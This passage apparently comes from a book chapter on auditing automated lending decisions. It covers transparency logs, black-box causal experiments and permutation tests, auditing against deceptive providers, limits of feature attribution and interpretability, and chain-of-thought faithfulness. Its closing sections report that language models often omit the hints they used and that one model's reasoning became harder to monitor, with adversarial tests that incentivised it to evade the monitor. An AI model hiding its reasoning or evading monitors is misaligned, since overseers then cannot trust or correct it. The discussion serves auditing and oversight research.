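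Transparency is harder to reconcile with availability, because the log will sometimes be unreachable. If the bank must stop making decisions whenever that happens, anyone who can disable the log can also stop the lending. If the bank may continue without logging, it can disable the log to avoid oversight. Continuing might be reasonable in a system that guards only against outsiders, but an unlimited exception would defeat the guarantee where the operator is the adversary.

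A workable compromise between these extremes would let the bank store signed records locally during a failure and submit them within a day, with a cap on the number of decisions it makes in the meantime. The auditor would treat a late or missing record as a violation, whatever the reason. For more serious decisions, such as seizing a customer's home, the rule could require the bank to wait for the log.

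Suppose each log is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If the bank needs receipts from two particular logs, it will fail to get them about 2 per cent of the time. If receipts from any two of three logs are enough, the failure rate falls to about 0.03 per cent, but the auditor then has to search all three logs because she does not know which two hold a given record.

### A lost key at the IACR

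Encrypted evidence is also useless without the decryption key, as the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) discovered in its 2025 election. According to the IACR, the election used Helios. Three trustees each held a share of the key, and the system needed all three shares to compute the result.

In *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, Turner quotes the association's statement that one trustee had "irretrievably lost their private key, an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two trustees had submitted their shares, but nobody could decrypt the result. The association declared the election void and scheduled a new one from 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. The trustee who had lost his key resigned.

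The public election page showed which trustees had submitted their shares, so outsiders could confirm why the count had failed, but they still could not get a result. The association had required all three shares so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. heise online's *WTF* comments that a group of cryptographers evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

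For the new election, the association adopted a rule under which any two of the three shares are enough, along with clearer written procedures for trustees. In general, if decryption needs $t$ shares out of $n$, the votes stay secret as long as no more than $t-1$ trustees collude, and decryption still works if up to $n-t$ shares are lost. The two limits always have the same sum:

$$(t-1) + (n-t) = n-1.$$

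With three trustees, the number of colluding trustees and the number of lost shares that a rule can tolerate add up to two. The original rule protected the votes against two colluding trustees but could not tolerate a lost share. The new rule tolerates one lost share, but any two colluding trustees can decrypt the votes. To protect against two colluding trustees and also tolerate one lost share, the association would need four trustees and a rule that requires three shares.

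The bank would face the same decision if it encrypted its decision records and divided the key between itself, the auditor and a regulator. If all three shares were required, the bank could block an inspection by claiming to have lost its own. If any two were enough, the auditor and the regulator could read the records without the bank, but either of them could also read the records with the bank's help. The bank is the adversary for transparency, so inspection should never require the bank's share.

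### Pairs of properties

The table lists the main interactions and the assumptions they depend on. The voting entries come from proofs, while most of the others come from experiments, individual cases or reasoning about the lending system.

| Properties | Relation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Universal verifiability and unconditional vote privacy | Conflict (Chevallier-Mames and colleagues) | All communication is public, and the check works even if some registered voters abstain |
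| Universal verifiability and receipt-freeness | Conflict (Chevallier-Mames and colleagues) | Voters have no private channel or voting booth |
| Computational vote privacy and individual verifiability | Privacy requires verifiability (Cortier and Lallemand) | Both rely on the same trusted parties, and there are no anonymous channels |
| Individual and universal verifiability, and a correct result | The two checks are not sufficient (Küsters and colleagues) | Dishonest voters cooperate with the machine or the bulletin board |
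| Verifiability and coercion-resistance | Conflict (Pankova and Willemson) | Coerced voters can spoil the count, and the coercer sees the verdict |
| Accountability and privacy | Conflict (Pankova and Willemson) | The evidence in a dispute shows what an honest person did |
| Explanations and secrecy of the model | Conflict | Attackers receive detailed explanations for inputs they choose |
| Explanations and privacy of training data | Conflict | The model responds differently to records it was trained on |
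| Disclosure of defences and resistance to attack | Small conflict in some cases (Fenaux and colleagues) | The defender reveals each choice, and outsiders cannot improve the defences |
| Open design and security | Support (Hall and colleagues) | Competent people examine the design, and developers repair flaws |
| Transparency and integrity of records | Transparency requires integrity | The observer relies on records that the adversary could otherwise change |
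| Transparency and availability of the service | Conflict | The service must stop when it cannot log its decisions |
| Secrecy and availability of encrypted evidence | Conflict | The number of people who hold key shares is fixed |

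## Finding causes by experiment when the system is closed

An auditor who has a complete and unaltered log of the bank's decisions may still not know whether an applicant's sex affected them. If the bank declined more women than men, the women may also have had lower incomes or shorter credit histories, which could explain the difference. The auditor needs to know how the bank would have treated the same application with a different entry for sex, but the log contains only one version of each application.

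A security engineer would treat this as a question about noninterference, with the applicant's sex as the protected input and the decision as the visible output, while a statistician would ask whether sex has a causal effect on the decision. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* that the two questions are equivalent, and used the result to design experiments on systems whose internals they could not inspect.

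### The outside analyst

Tschantz and colleagues wanted to find out how websites use data about their visitors. An analyst studying this has no access to the program and no model of it. She cannot see or control its internal state, and she knows little about its surroundings, such as what advertisers are doing. She can choose some of the inputs and see some of the outputs.

Most earlier methods for tracing information assumed more access than this, because engineers used them on their own programs and could inspect the code or run it repeatedly from the same starting point. An auditor who sends test applications through the bank's website can do neither. Clarkson and Schneider also assume an observer who can restart the system at will, which she cannot do.

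### Interference as a causal effect

In computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, $\mathrm{do}(X:=x)$ means that an experimenter sets $X$ to $x$, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Setting a value is different from observing it. Women who apply to the bank may have lower incomes than men, but changing "male" to "female" on an application does not change the stated income.

Let $H$ be the protected inputs, $L$ all the other inputs, and $O$ the outputs that the analyst sees. Tschantz and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that a system has interference if and only if there are values $h_1$, $h_2$ and $\ell$ for which

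$$P(O \mid \mathrm{do}(H:=h_1), \mathrm{do}(L:=\ell)) \neq P(O \mid \mathrm{do}(H:=h_2), \mathrm{do}(L:=\ell)).$$

In other words, the protected inputs can have a causal effect on the outputs while the other inputs stay fixed.

The proof translates the system into a causal model with one variable for each input, internal state and output at each step. In both, the next state depends only on the present state, the present input and chance. Multiplying the probabilities step by step shows that setting the inputs in the causal model gives the same distribution of outputs as running the system on those inputs. Interference means that two input sequences that differ only in $H$ produce different output distributions, which is what the inequality expresses.

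An auditor cannot hold fixed the inputs she doesn't control, such as the reply the bank gets from its credit-history supplier. Tschantz and colleagues address this problem by treating Google and its advertisers as one system, so that messages between them become internal events. The auditor can do the same with the bank and its supplier, but then an effect shows only that sex matters somewhere in the combined system. The bank's model might treat everyone alike while the supplier sends worse reports about women.

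### Why an outsider cannot be certain

In Theorem 1, Tschantz and colleagues prove that black-box testing cannot establish interference with certainty. Any black-box method that ever reports interference can also report it where there is none, which makes the method unsound. Suppose the auditor sends in a series of applications, sees the bank approve the men and decline the women, and reports interference. A second bank's computer might ignore the applications and read its answers from a fixed list. If that list happened to contain the same answers in the same order, the auditor would see the same results and report interference, but the report would be false.

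A companion theorem shows that the auditor cannot be certain that interference is absent, provided that at least two protected inputs and two visible outputs are possible. For any system that passes her tests, there could be another that gives the same outputs for every input she tried and a different output for one she did not try. Both theorems hold even if she sees every input and output, because without a model, too many different systems fit what she has seen.

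The argument for Theorem 1 depends on the auditor getting only one pass through the system. If she could return a deterministic system to its starting state and repeat the series with one entry changed, the fixed list would produce the same answers again, so a different answer would prove interference. If she can't reset the system, she can use randomization instead.

### Random assignment and the permutation test

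If the auditor randomly decides which applications say "female", a fixed list of answers will favour the men only by chance, and she can calculate how likely that is. Random assignment therefore does not contradict Theorem 1, because it replaces certainty with a known risk of a false alarm.

Suppose the auditor prepares 20 fictitious applications with similar finances and randomly marks ten as coming from women and ten from men. She sends them at the same time through the same channel, so that nothing else differs systematically between the groups. Before she sees any answers, she chooses a test statistic, a number that should be large if sex matters. Here it is approvals for men minus approvals for women.

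There are $\binom{20}{10} = 184{,}756$ ways to choose the ten "male" applications, all equally likely. If sex has no effect, the bank would have given each application the same answer under any of these assignments. The auditor can therefore calculate the statistic for every assignment. The $p$-value is the share of assignments that give a statistic at least as large as the one she observed.

Suppose the bank approves nine of the men and three of the women. Of the 12 approved applications, at least nine fall in the male group under

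$$\binom{12}{9}\binom{8}{1} + \binom{12}{10}\binom{8}{0} = 1{,}760 + 66 = 1{,}826$$

assignments, so $p = 1{,}826/184{,}756$, or about 1 per cent. With eight men and four women approved, $p$ would be about 8.5 per cent, above the customary limit of 5 per cent. The smallest possible value is $1/184{,}756$, or about 0.0005 per cent, which requires the bank to approve all ten men and none of the women. A $p$-value is the probability of seeing such a difference if sex has no effect. It is not the probability that the bank is innocent.

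Small experiments cannot produce strong evidence, however clear their results look. Tschantz and colleagues point out that an earlier study of Google's ads compared three browsers, and that a permutation test on three browsers cannot give a $p$-value below $1/6$. Choosing the statistic in advance also matters, because an auditor who tries 20 independent statistics at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm.

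The permutation test does not assume that the applications are independent or that the results follow a particular distribution. Tschantz and colleagues compared it with the chi-squared test in 20 runs, each with ten automated browsers, five of which first visited car websites. A permutation test that counted car-related ads found a significant difference in 18 runs, and the chi-squared test found one in all 20. When they repeated the experiment without sending any browser to the car sites, the permutation test gave one false alarm and the chi-squared test gave 12. The chi-squared test had treated the ads as independent observations, although ads shown to the same browser are related.

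### Effects and their absence

One well-chosen comparison can reveal an effect, but showing that there is none would require checking every combination of inputs for every way the outputs might differ. If the bank's model disadvantages only women over 60 in one district, 20 applications from elsewhere would not reveal it. Even if the test applications trigger the effect, a small sample may miss it. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that showing noninterference scientifically would require building a theory of how the system works and proving noninterference within that theory.

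A weaker claim is possible if the auditor can submit both versions of an application to an unchanging model. Suppose she draws 300 applications at random from the bank's real ones, changes only the entry for sex, and finds that no decision changes. If the change altered the decision for 1 per cent of the bank's applications, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 per cent. So she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the entry affects the decision for at most about 1 per cent of applications, though the affected applications could all come from one group, such as women over 60 in one district.

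### AdFisher and Google's ads

*Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) applied the method on a much larger scale. Google's Ad Settings page let people see and edit what Google had inferred about their interests, age and sex. Datta and colleagues built AdFisher, a program that simulates web users, to test whether the page showed users what affected their ads and whether changing the settings changed the ads they saw. They ran 21 experiments in which 17,370 simulated users received over 600,000 ads.

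Their hardware could run only ten browsers at a time, so they ran each experiment in blocks of ten. Each browser started with no history, and AdFisher randomly assigned the browsers in each block to two groups. The permutation test exchanged browsers only within a block, so changes in the ads from one day to the next could not be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

An experiment in May 2014 tested whether the gender setting affected the ads shown to people looking for work. It used 1,000 browsers in 100 blocks, with half the browsers set to female and half to male. All of them then visited 100 popular employment websites and collected ads from the *Times of India* website.

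Datta and colleagues did not know in advance which ads might differ, so they used the ads from 900 browsers to train a classifier, a program that guesses a browser's group from its ads. Their test statistic was the classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 browsers, which kept the data for finding a pattern separate from the data for testing it. The classifier was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. From a million random reassignments, they estimated a $p$-value of at most 0.0000053. Correcting for their five experiments on gender raised it to 0.0000265.

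The difference came mainly from two ads for a career coaching service that advertised executive jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

The other four gender experiments found no significant difference. One of them repeated the May design in July, and the classifier was right only 55 per cent of the time ($p = 0.20$). By then, the coaching service's ads had fallen from 2,170 showings to 48, all of them to the male group. The May result is strong evidence of an effect at that time, but it depended on a single advertiser and provides little evidence about Google's ads in general.

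The results on transparency were more consistent. In another experiment with 1,000 browsers, half visited 100 websites about substance abuse and the other half waited. The browsers that had visited the sites saw ads for a rehabilitation centre 3,309 times (16 per cent of their ads), while the others never saw them. Yet the Ad Settings page, which Google provided to inform users, listed no interests for any of the browsers, so it had left out something that affected the ads they saw. Three variations of the experiment, including one on the *Guardian* website, also found significant differences in the ads.

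The settings did give users some control. Browsers that removed an apparent interest in dating from the page received 34 ads with related keywords, compared with 109 for browsers that kept it.

Datta and colleagues could not determine who was responsible for the difference between men and women. The advertiser might have asked Google to show the ads to men, or might have got around Google's rules by choosing characteristics that men tend to share. Google's software might also have learned from users' behaviour that men were more likely to click. The rehabilitation centre's own site was among the 100, so its ads may have been remarketing, which shows people ads for websites they have already visited. The experiments could not confirm that explanation either. Datta and colleagues note that Google and the advertiser each had enough information to audit the other.

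A test of the bank from outside would have the same limitation. It might show that sex affected decisions, but not whether the cause was the model, the credit-history supplier or the loan officers. To find out, the auditor would need records of what passed between them.

### What breaks the inference

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start, and the result can still mislead if applicants affect one another. Tschantz and colleagues found that a browser running alone saw a wider range of ads than one running alongside seven others, with 37 different ads against 25 in one trial. The permutation test can still validly test whether sex has any effect, because if it has no effect on anyone, the assignment cannot change the results. But the difference between the groups can misstate the size of the effect. Suppose the bank has money for ten loans and would give five to each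 group if it ignored sex. If bias leads it to give three of the women's loans to men instead, men get eight loans and women get two, a difference of six, although only three women lost a loan.

A model update during the test could look like discrimination if the auditor sent all the men's applications before the update and all the women's after it. Sending mixed batches, as AdFisher did, prevents this error, but the overall result then combines the behavior of the old and new models.

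Correlated inputs make it unclear what the auditor has changed. Websites about substance abuse also cover other subjects, so Datta and colleagues could attribute the ads to visits to those sites but not to an interest in substance abuse. First names used to indicate sex may also indicate age or ethnicity. Changing only the entry for sex avoids this problem, but it would not detect a model that does not use that entry and penalises part-time work, which may be more common among women. The auditor has to decide beforehand whether such a penalty counts as an effect of sex.

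Finally, the bank may recognise the test applications and treat them differently. Datta and colleagues concede that they could not generalise their findings to ordinary users if Google behaved differently when it detected an experiment. They thought it unlikely that Google would behave questionably only towards people looking for such behaviour. A bank, however, would have an incentive to behave well only when it is being tested.

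### Answers prepared for the auditor

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind, citing a 2025 Reuters report. Regulators in Japan searched Meta's public ad library for fraudulent ads. According to the report, Meta tracked the regulators' search terms, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the ads it found. This made the problem look smaller without Meta having to check advertisers systematically.

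It takes very few false answers to pass a statistical audit. Suppose an auditor compares the approval rates of two groups and fails the bank if the gap exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the true gap is $d$ and the smaller group contains $n_{\min}$ test applications, one false answer can reduce the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$. The bank therefore has to change at least

$$\lceil (|d|-\varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \rceil$$

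answers. In an audit with 400 applications, half from each group, Godinot and colleagues calculate that two false answers are enough to hide an excess of one percentage point.

The auditor can include canaries, test applications for which she already knows the genuine answer, perhaps because she has submitted them as an ordinary customer. If the bank changes $m$ of $n$ answers and fails to recognise each of $k$ canaries with probability $q$, she detects the deception with probability

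$$1-\left(1-\frac{qm}{n}\right)^k.$$

With two false answers among 400, five canaries and $q = 0.8$, this is only 2 per cent. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) presents a related method in which auditors detect manipulation using what they already know about the correct answers. The paper also warns that a platform can change its model after a one-time audit.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage such a change can do. They assume that the company must keep its answers for the $B$ people the auditor checked but can change them for everyone else. Let $N$ be the number of people whose answers the company could change to widen the gap, and let $s_{\max}$ be the size of the larger group. Whichever people the auditor checks, the company can widen the gap by at least

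$$\max\left\{\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}},\,0\right\}.$$

Suppose the bank has 500 male and 500 female applicants and approves 300 in each group. It could widen the gap by approving the 200 declined men and declining the 300 approved women, so $N = 500$. Even if the auditor checks 100 of these 500 people, the bank can raise the gap from zero to 80 percentage points.

This is a worst case, because the company can choose any set of answers, however odd the resulting model would be. Verma and colleagues tested ordinary models on data that included German credit records and found smaller gaps than the theory allows. Larger audits reduced the gaps but did not eliminate them. Choosing people close to the boundary between approval and rejection worked better than choosing at random. However, *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proves that, for sufficiently flexible models,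 no method of choosing test cases does better than random sampling. The paper argues that regulators need more than black-box access.

### Access that restores the guarantee

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test cases from the bank. The bank and the auditor agree on a large set of applications, and the bank commits to its answers for all of them. The auditor then retrieves the answers for a random sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone read entries in a database without revealing which ones. The bank cannot adapt its answers to the sample because it never learns which applications were sampled. For a small database, retrieving an entry takes about a millisecond.

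The bank now has to falsify more answers to be confident of passing. Suppose it wants to hide the same excess of one percentage point when the auditor samples 400 applications from a balanced set of 2,000. Godinot and colleagues' formula gives the bank a 95 per cent chance of passing if it falsifies 220 answers. With five canaries, the auditor would then have a 37 per cent chance of detecting the deception, instead of 2 per cent.

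The improvement is probably smaller than this, because the formula gives a sufficient number of false answers, not the minimum. If the bank approves about half of each group, a normal approximation suggests that about 84 false answers would be enough, which lowers the detection probability to 16 per cent. In Godinot and colleagues' own calculations for three datasets, including one on credit card defaults, hiding the sample often roughly doubled the probability of detection. Where one group was very small, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

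Even when the sample is hidden, the bank can also answer the whole set with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. Only the canaries connect the audit to the bank's ordinary service, and they work only if the bank does not recognise them.

Auditors can also pool their results, which gives them more test cases but allows the platform to cheat through one of the auditors. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a system that compares each auditor's new reports with that auditor's earlier ones rather than with other auditors' reports, so it does not penalise honest auditors who have unusual samples. According to the paper, cryptographic proofs of the joint calculation are not enough, because they do not show that an auditor reported the model's real answers.

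The safeguard against fairwashing is a stronger remedy. The bank commits to one model and logs a proof for every real decision before the auditor draws her sample. This also covers decisions made after the audit, which the company in Verma and colleagues' work was free to change.

The same commitment makes the causal question easier to answer. The auditor takes a logged application $x$, changes only the entry for sex to obtain $x'$, and requires the bank to prove that the committed model $f$ produced both scores. If $f(x) \neq f(x')$, she has proved, under the usual cryptographic assumptions, that the entry affects the score. Because the proofs guarantee that the same fixed function produced both scores, Theorem 1 is no longer an obstacle, and the bank gains nothing by recognising her test. She can run the test without seeing the model's weights.

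This proof covers only the model. A loan officer who overrules its scores may treat men and women differently, and nobody can return him to his starting state and show him the same application again. To test the officers, the auditor still needs random assignment and fake applications that the officers cannot tell from real ones.

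## Finding causes inside a learned model

The commitment scheme lets the auditor test any change to an application she thinks of, but it does not help her decide which changes to test. A legislator might therefore also give her the model's weights, reasoning that someone who can see the whole model can see why it declined an applicant.

### Three kinds of knowledge about a program

Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three kinds of knowledge that this theory runs together. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm that a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. (Creel, a philosopher, uses "transparency" for what a skilled person can know about a program, not for a guarantee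 to a named observer.)

People can have one kind of knowledge without the others. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model through two standard cosmology packages and discovered coding errors. They had known the algorithm but not what the code did. In balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal this. Someone reading the code may also miss bias in the data. If police arrest people of one ethnicity more often for the same crimes, a score that predicts reoffending from past arrests will be biased even if the code contains no error.

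Logs, attestation and proofs of computation mostly provide run transparency, since the bank's auditor can use them to establish which model scored which input. Disclosing the weights adds structural knowledge, at least for a small network. Creel notes that someone with the weights and the input could trace every neuron's response to the final classification, yet still not know why the network classified correctly or how much each neuron contributed. The bank's engineers know the training algorithm exactly, but training produced a second algorithm, the scoring rule, that nobody wrote or can state in lending terms.

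### Every step but no reason

Suppose the bank's model is a small neural network with 30 inputs, two layers of 100 hidden units each, and one output. It has

$$30 \times 100 + 100 \times 100 + 100 \times 1 = 13{,}100$$

weights, apart from a constant for each unit. Scoring an application takes one multiplication per weight. At ten seconds each, the auditor could check every multiplication by hand in about 36 hours.

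She might find that unit 57 in the last hidden layer had the value 0.83 and lowered the score by 0.4. The unit is a cause of the lower score, since the score would have been 0.4 higher if the unit had been inactive. But lending laws don't refer to hidden units, so she would still need to find out what unit 57 responds to. To do that, she would have to look at the 100 units that feed it, each of which depends on all 30 inputs.

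The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposed testing transparency by whether a person can step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. This network arguably passes. Creel objects that tracing one input to one output is not enough to make a whole model transparent. The auditor needs a cause that she can express in terms such as debts or missed payments and that also holds for similar applicants.

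The weights are still useful to the auditor because she can run the model as often as she likes without asking the bank. But there are too many possible experiments to run them all. Thirty inputs form 435 pairs, and even if each input had only two possible values, there would be over a billion different applications. Each run tests only one application, so she has to choose which ones to test.

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can tamper with a model in ways that an auditor with realistic computing power cannot detect, even when the model is fully disclosed, including its weights.

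### Attribution to single inputs

Nobody can tell from a model's weights alone why it produced an output, so researchers have developed methods that calculate a reason. Feature attribution methods give each input a number that is supposed to show how much it contributed to the output. Two of the most common, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, compare the applicant with a baseline. SHAP usually uses the training data as its baseline, while Integrated Gradients uses a single reference example.

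Both methods are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the applicant's score $f(x)$ and the average score on the baseline $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X).$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the score is a sum of functions that each take one input, the attribution to each input depends only on that input's function.

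*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these properties make the methods unreliable for the questions people usually ask. A small example shows why. An applicant has debts of €10,000, the reference applicant has debts of €30,000, and three possible models treat debt differently.

| Model | Score at €8,000 | Score at €10,000 | Score at €12,000 | Score at €30,000 | Attribution to debt |
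|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 | 60 | 59 | 50 | +10 |
| B | 56 | 60 | 64 | 50 | +10 |
| C | 61 | 60 | 59 | 75 | −15 |

If debt is the only input, completeness requires its attribution to be the score at €10,000 minus the score at €30,000. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, but paying off €2,000 would raise the applicant's score under A and lower it under B, which might treat a modest debt as a sign of experience with credit. Models A and C give the applicant the same score for any debt between €8,000 and €12,000, but their attributions have opposite signs. Linearity extends the example to models with 29 other inputs whose effects are added to that of debt.

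The theorem covers any attempt to choose between two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, for example that the score rises or falls with debt. Let sensitivity be the probability of recognising a falling score, and specificity the probability of recognising a rising one, each taken for the least favourable model. For every complete and linear method, and every way of interpreting its output,

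$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so even the best interpretation of the attributions guarantees no more than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that behave one way near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption, but a linear scoring rule does not, and most attribution methods describe linear rules correctly.

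A worst-case theorem does not settle whether attributions work on the models that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing at both tasks. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as the gradient, sometimes did better on tabular data like the bank's, but were also close to guessing on images.

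Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values (the attributions SHAP calculates) close to zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion does not follow without further assumptions about the model.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated inputs makes attribution to individual inputs fail. It also gives a positive result for attribution to groups of inputs, though someone still has to find the right groups. Group attribution suits lending, where a debt may be harmless at one income and ruinous at another, so neither figure alone explains a refusal.

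Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly. In their experiments, the correct answers came from 20 altered copies of each example, which an auditor could produce herself. In the table above, a single run at €8,000 distinguishes A from B. If a letter to an applicant includes the sentence "With debts of €8,000 you would have scored 61", the auditor can check it, whereas an applicant can't tell from "Debt contributed +10" what to do. The bank would still have to limit such answers, because they reveal information about the model.

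### Experiments on the hidden units

With the weights, the auditor can also experiment inside the network. An activation is the number that a hidden unit produces for a given input. She runs the model on an application $x$ and on a changed version $x'$, and records the activations. She then runs $x$ again, but replaces the activation of one unit, $h_u$, with the value it had for $x'$, and compares

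$$f(x) \quad\text{with}\quad f\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h_u := h_u(x'))\big).$$

If the score moves towards $f(x')$, the unit carries some of the effect of the change. This causal experiment is better controlled than one an outsider can run, because the auditor can return the network to exactly the same state each time.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers combine many such experiments to try to recover understandable algorithms from trained networks. They may look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own, and then interpret what its units compute. Or they may start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that correspond to its steps.

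Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether these methods lead to a single explanation. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case they found overwhelming evidence that the explanation was not unique. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the same network in causal tests, and a single algorithm could match different parts of it.

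An artificial network with four hidden units shows how this can happen. It refers an application to a loan officer if exactly one of two warnings applies. Let $A$ and $B$ be 1 if the corresponding warning applies and 0 otherwise, and let $[z]_+$ be $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The units are

$$u_1=[A-B]_+,\quad u_2=[B-A]_+,\quad v_1=[A+B]_+,\quad v_2=[A+B-1]_+,$$

and the network refers the application if $s = u_1+u_2+v_1-2v_2$ is greater than 0.5.

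| Warnings | $u_1+u_2$ | $v_1-2v_2$ | $s$ | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Only $A$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Only $B$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The $u$ units alone give the right decision in every row, and so do the $v$ units. Of the 16 possible subsets of the four units, six reproduce all the decisions, but only these two pairs do so without an unnecessary unit. An auditor who finds the $u$ units will report that the network detects one warning without the other. If she finds the $v$ units, she will report that it counts the warnings and cancels the referral when there are two. If she switches off each pair separately, no decision changes, so she might conclude that neither pair matters, but switching off all four units stops every referral.

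The two reports match on all four rows but not on new kinds of input. Suppose the bank replaces the yes-or-no warnings with probabilities, and an applicant has 0.5 for each. The $u$ units then add up to 0, suggesting no referral, while the $v$ units give 1, suggesting a referral. The whole network refers the application. The auditor's explanation could therefore pass every test on the old data and fail when the data changed.

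Méloux and colleagues studied toy problems, so their results do not show how many explanations a large model has. But nobody can list every candidate explanation for a large model, so an auditor who has found one cannot assume it is the only one. That is a serious problem if the bank says that the model penalises debt, she says that it penalises certain districts, and both explanations fit the experiments. It matters little if she only wants to predict or repair the model's behaviour, since several explanations may work equally well for that. Méloux and colleagues refer to a framework that requires several complementary kinds of evidence for an explanation. The example with probabilities suggests one kind, which comes from running the model on an input for which the explanations predict different outputs.

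Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied language models at Anthropic and tried to describe their internal causes in words. As Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, their "Jacobian lens" measures how each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so picks out concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, report that these concepts appear in a band of intermediate layers. Their commentary, which Anthropic invited, is informed but not a replication, and the paper was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions.

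An auditor would find a concept such as "recent divorce" much more useful than "unit 57". But an average over contexts may not describe the case in dispute. If an activation makes a word 30 percentage points more likely in half of all contexts and 30 points less likely in the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters in every context. The lens also covers only what a model could put into words. According to the theory behind the paper, most processing stays automatic and inaccessible, so the lens could miss a cause in that part of the model.

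### Reasons that a model writes down

Suppose the bank also uses a language model that reads applicants' documents, writes out its reasoning (called a chain of thought) and then recommends a decision. The chain of thought is the easiest evidence for an auditor to read, but it helps her only if it is faithful, meaning that it states what caused the recommendation.

One way to measure the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning is to ask the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the experimenter checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) did this with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so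 39 per cent of the time.

At such a rate, an auditor who reads the model's reasoning can discover a problem but badly underestimate its size. Suppose applicants' names change the recommendation in 200 of 10,000 applications, and the name appears in the reasoning in 25 per cent of those cases. An auditor who read all 10,000 texts would find 50 cases and miss 150. The hint experiments used examination questions, so the rate for loan applications could be quite different, and both models are now old.

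More recent evidence concerns monitorability, the extent to which a model's written reasoning lets a monitor detect misbehaviour. Incomplete reasoning can still be monitorable if it contains enough incriminating text to raise an alarm. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the model card for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, that it showed "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). According to *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, the company tested the model under ordinary conditions and under adversarial conditions that gave it an incentive to evade the monitor.

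OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* qualifies the finding. The concern that models of this class could evade monitoring rests largely on the adversarial tests, in which OpenAI told the model to evade it. The company saw no evidence that the model hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and the results suggest that a model can behave better on average while its written reasoning becomes weaker evidence of how it behaves.

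Forkast also reports that a measure of how well the models can control their chain of thought rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra. Forkast presents this as an improvement, and it may be one for developers who want a model to follow instructions. An auditor has reason to disagree, because a chain of thought that the model can control is a less reliable record of what the model did.

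Researchers expected chain-of-thought evidence to be vulnerable. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* cites a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile". Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says experts were alarmed by Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until humans could no longer follow any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

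The bank's auditor can still use written reasons to decide what to test. If the stated reason for an unfavorable recommendation is the applicant's debts, she can lower the debt figure and run the model again. If the recommendation does not change, the stated reason was at best incomplete. This test can expose a false reason, but it does not reveal a cause that the text leaves out.

### What the records of the Hugging Face incident established

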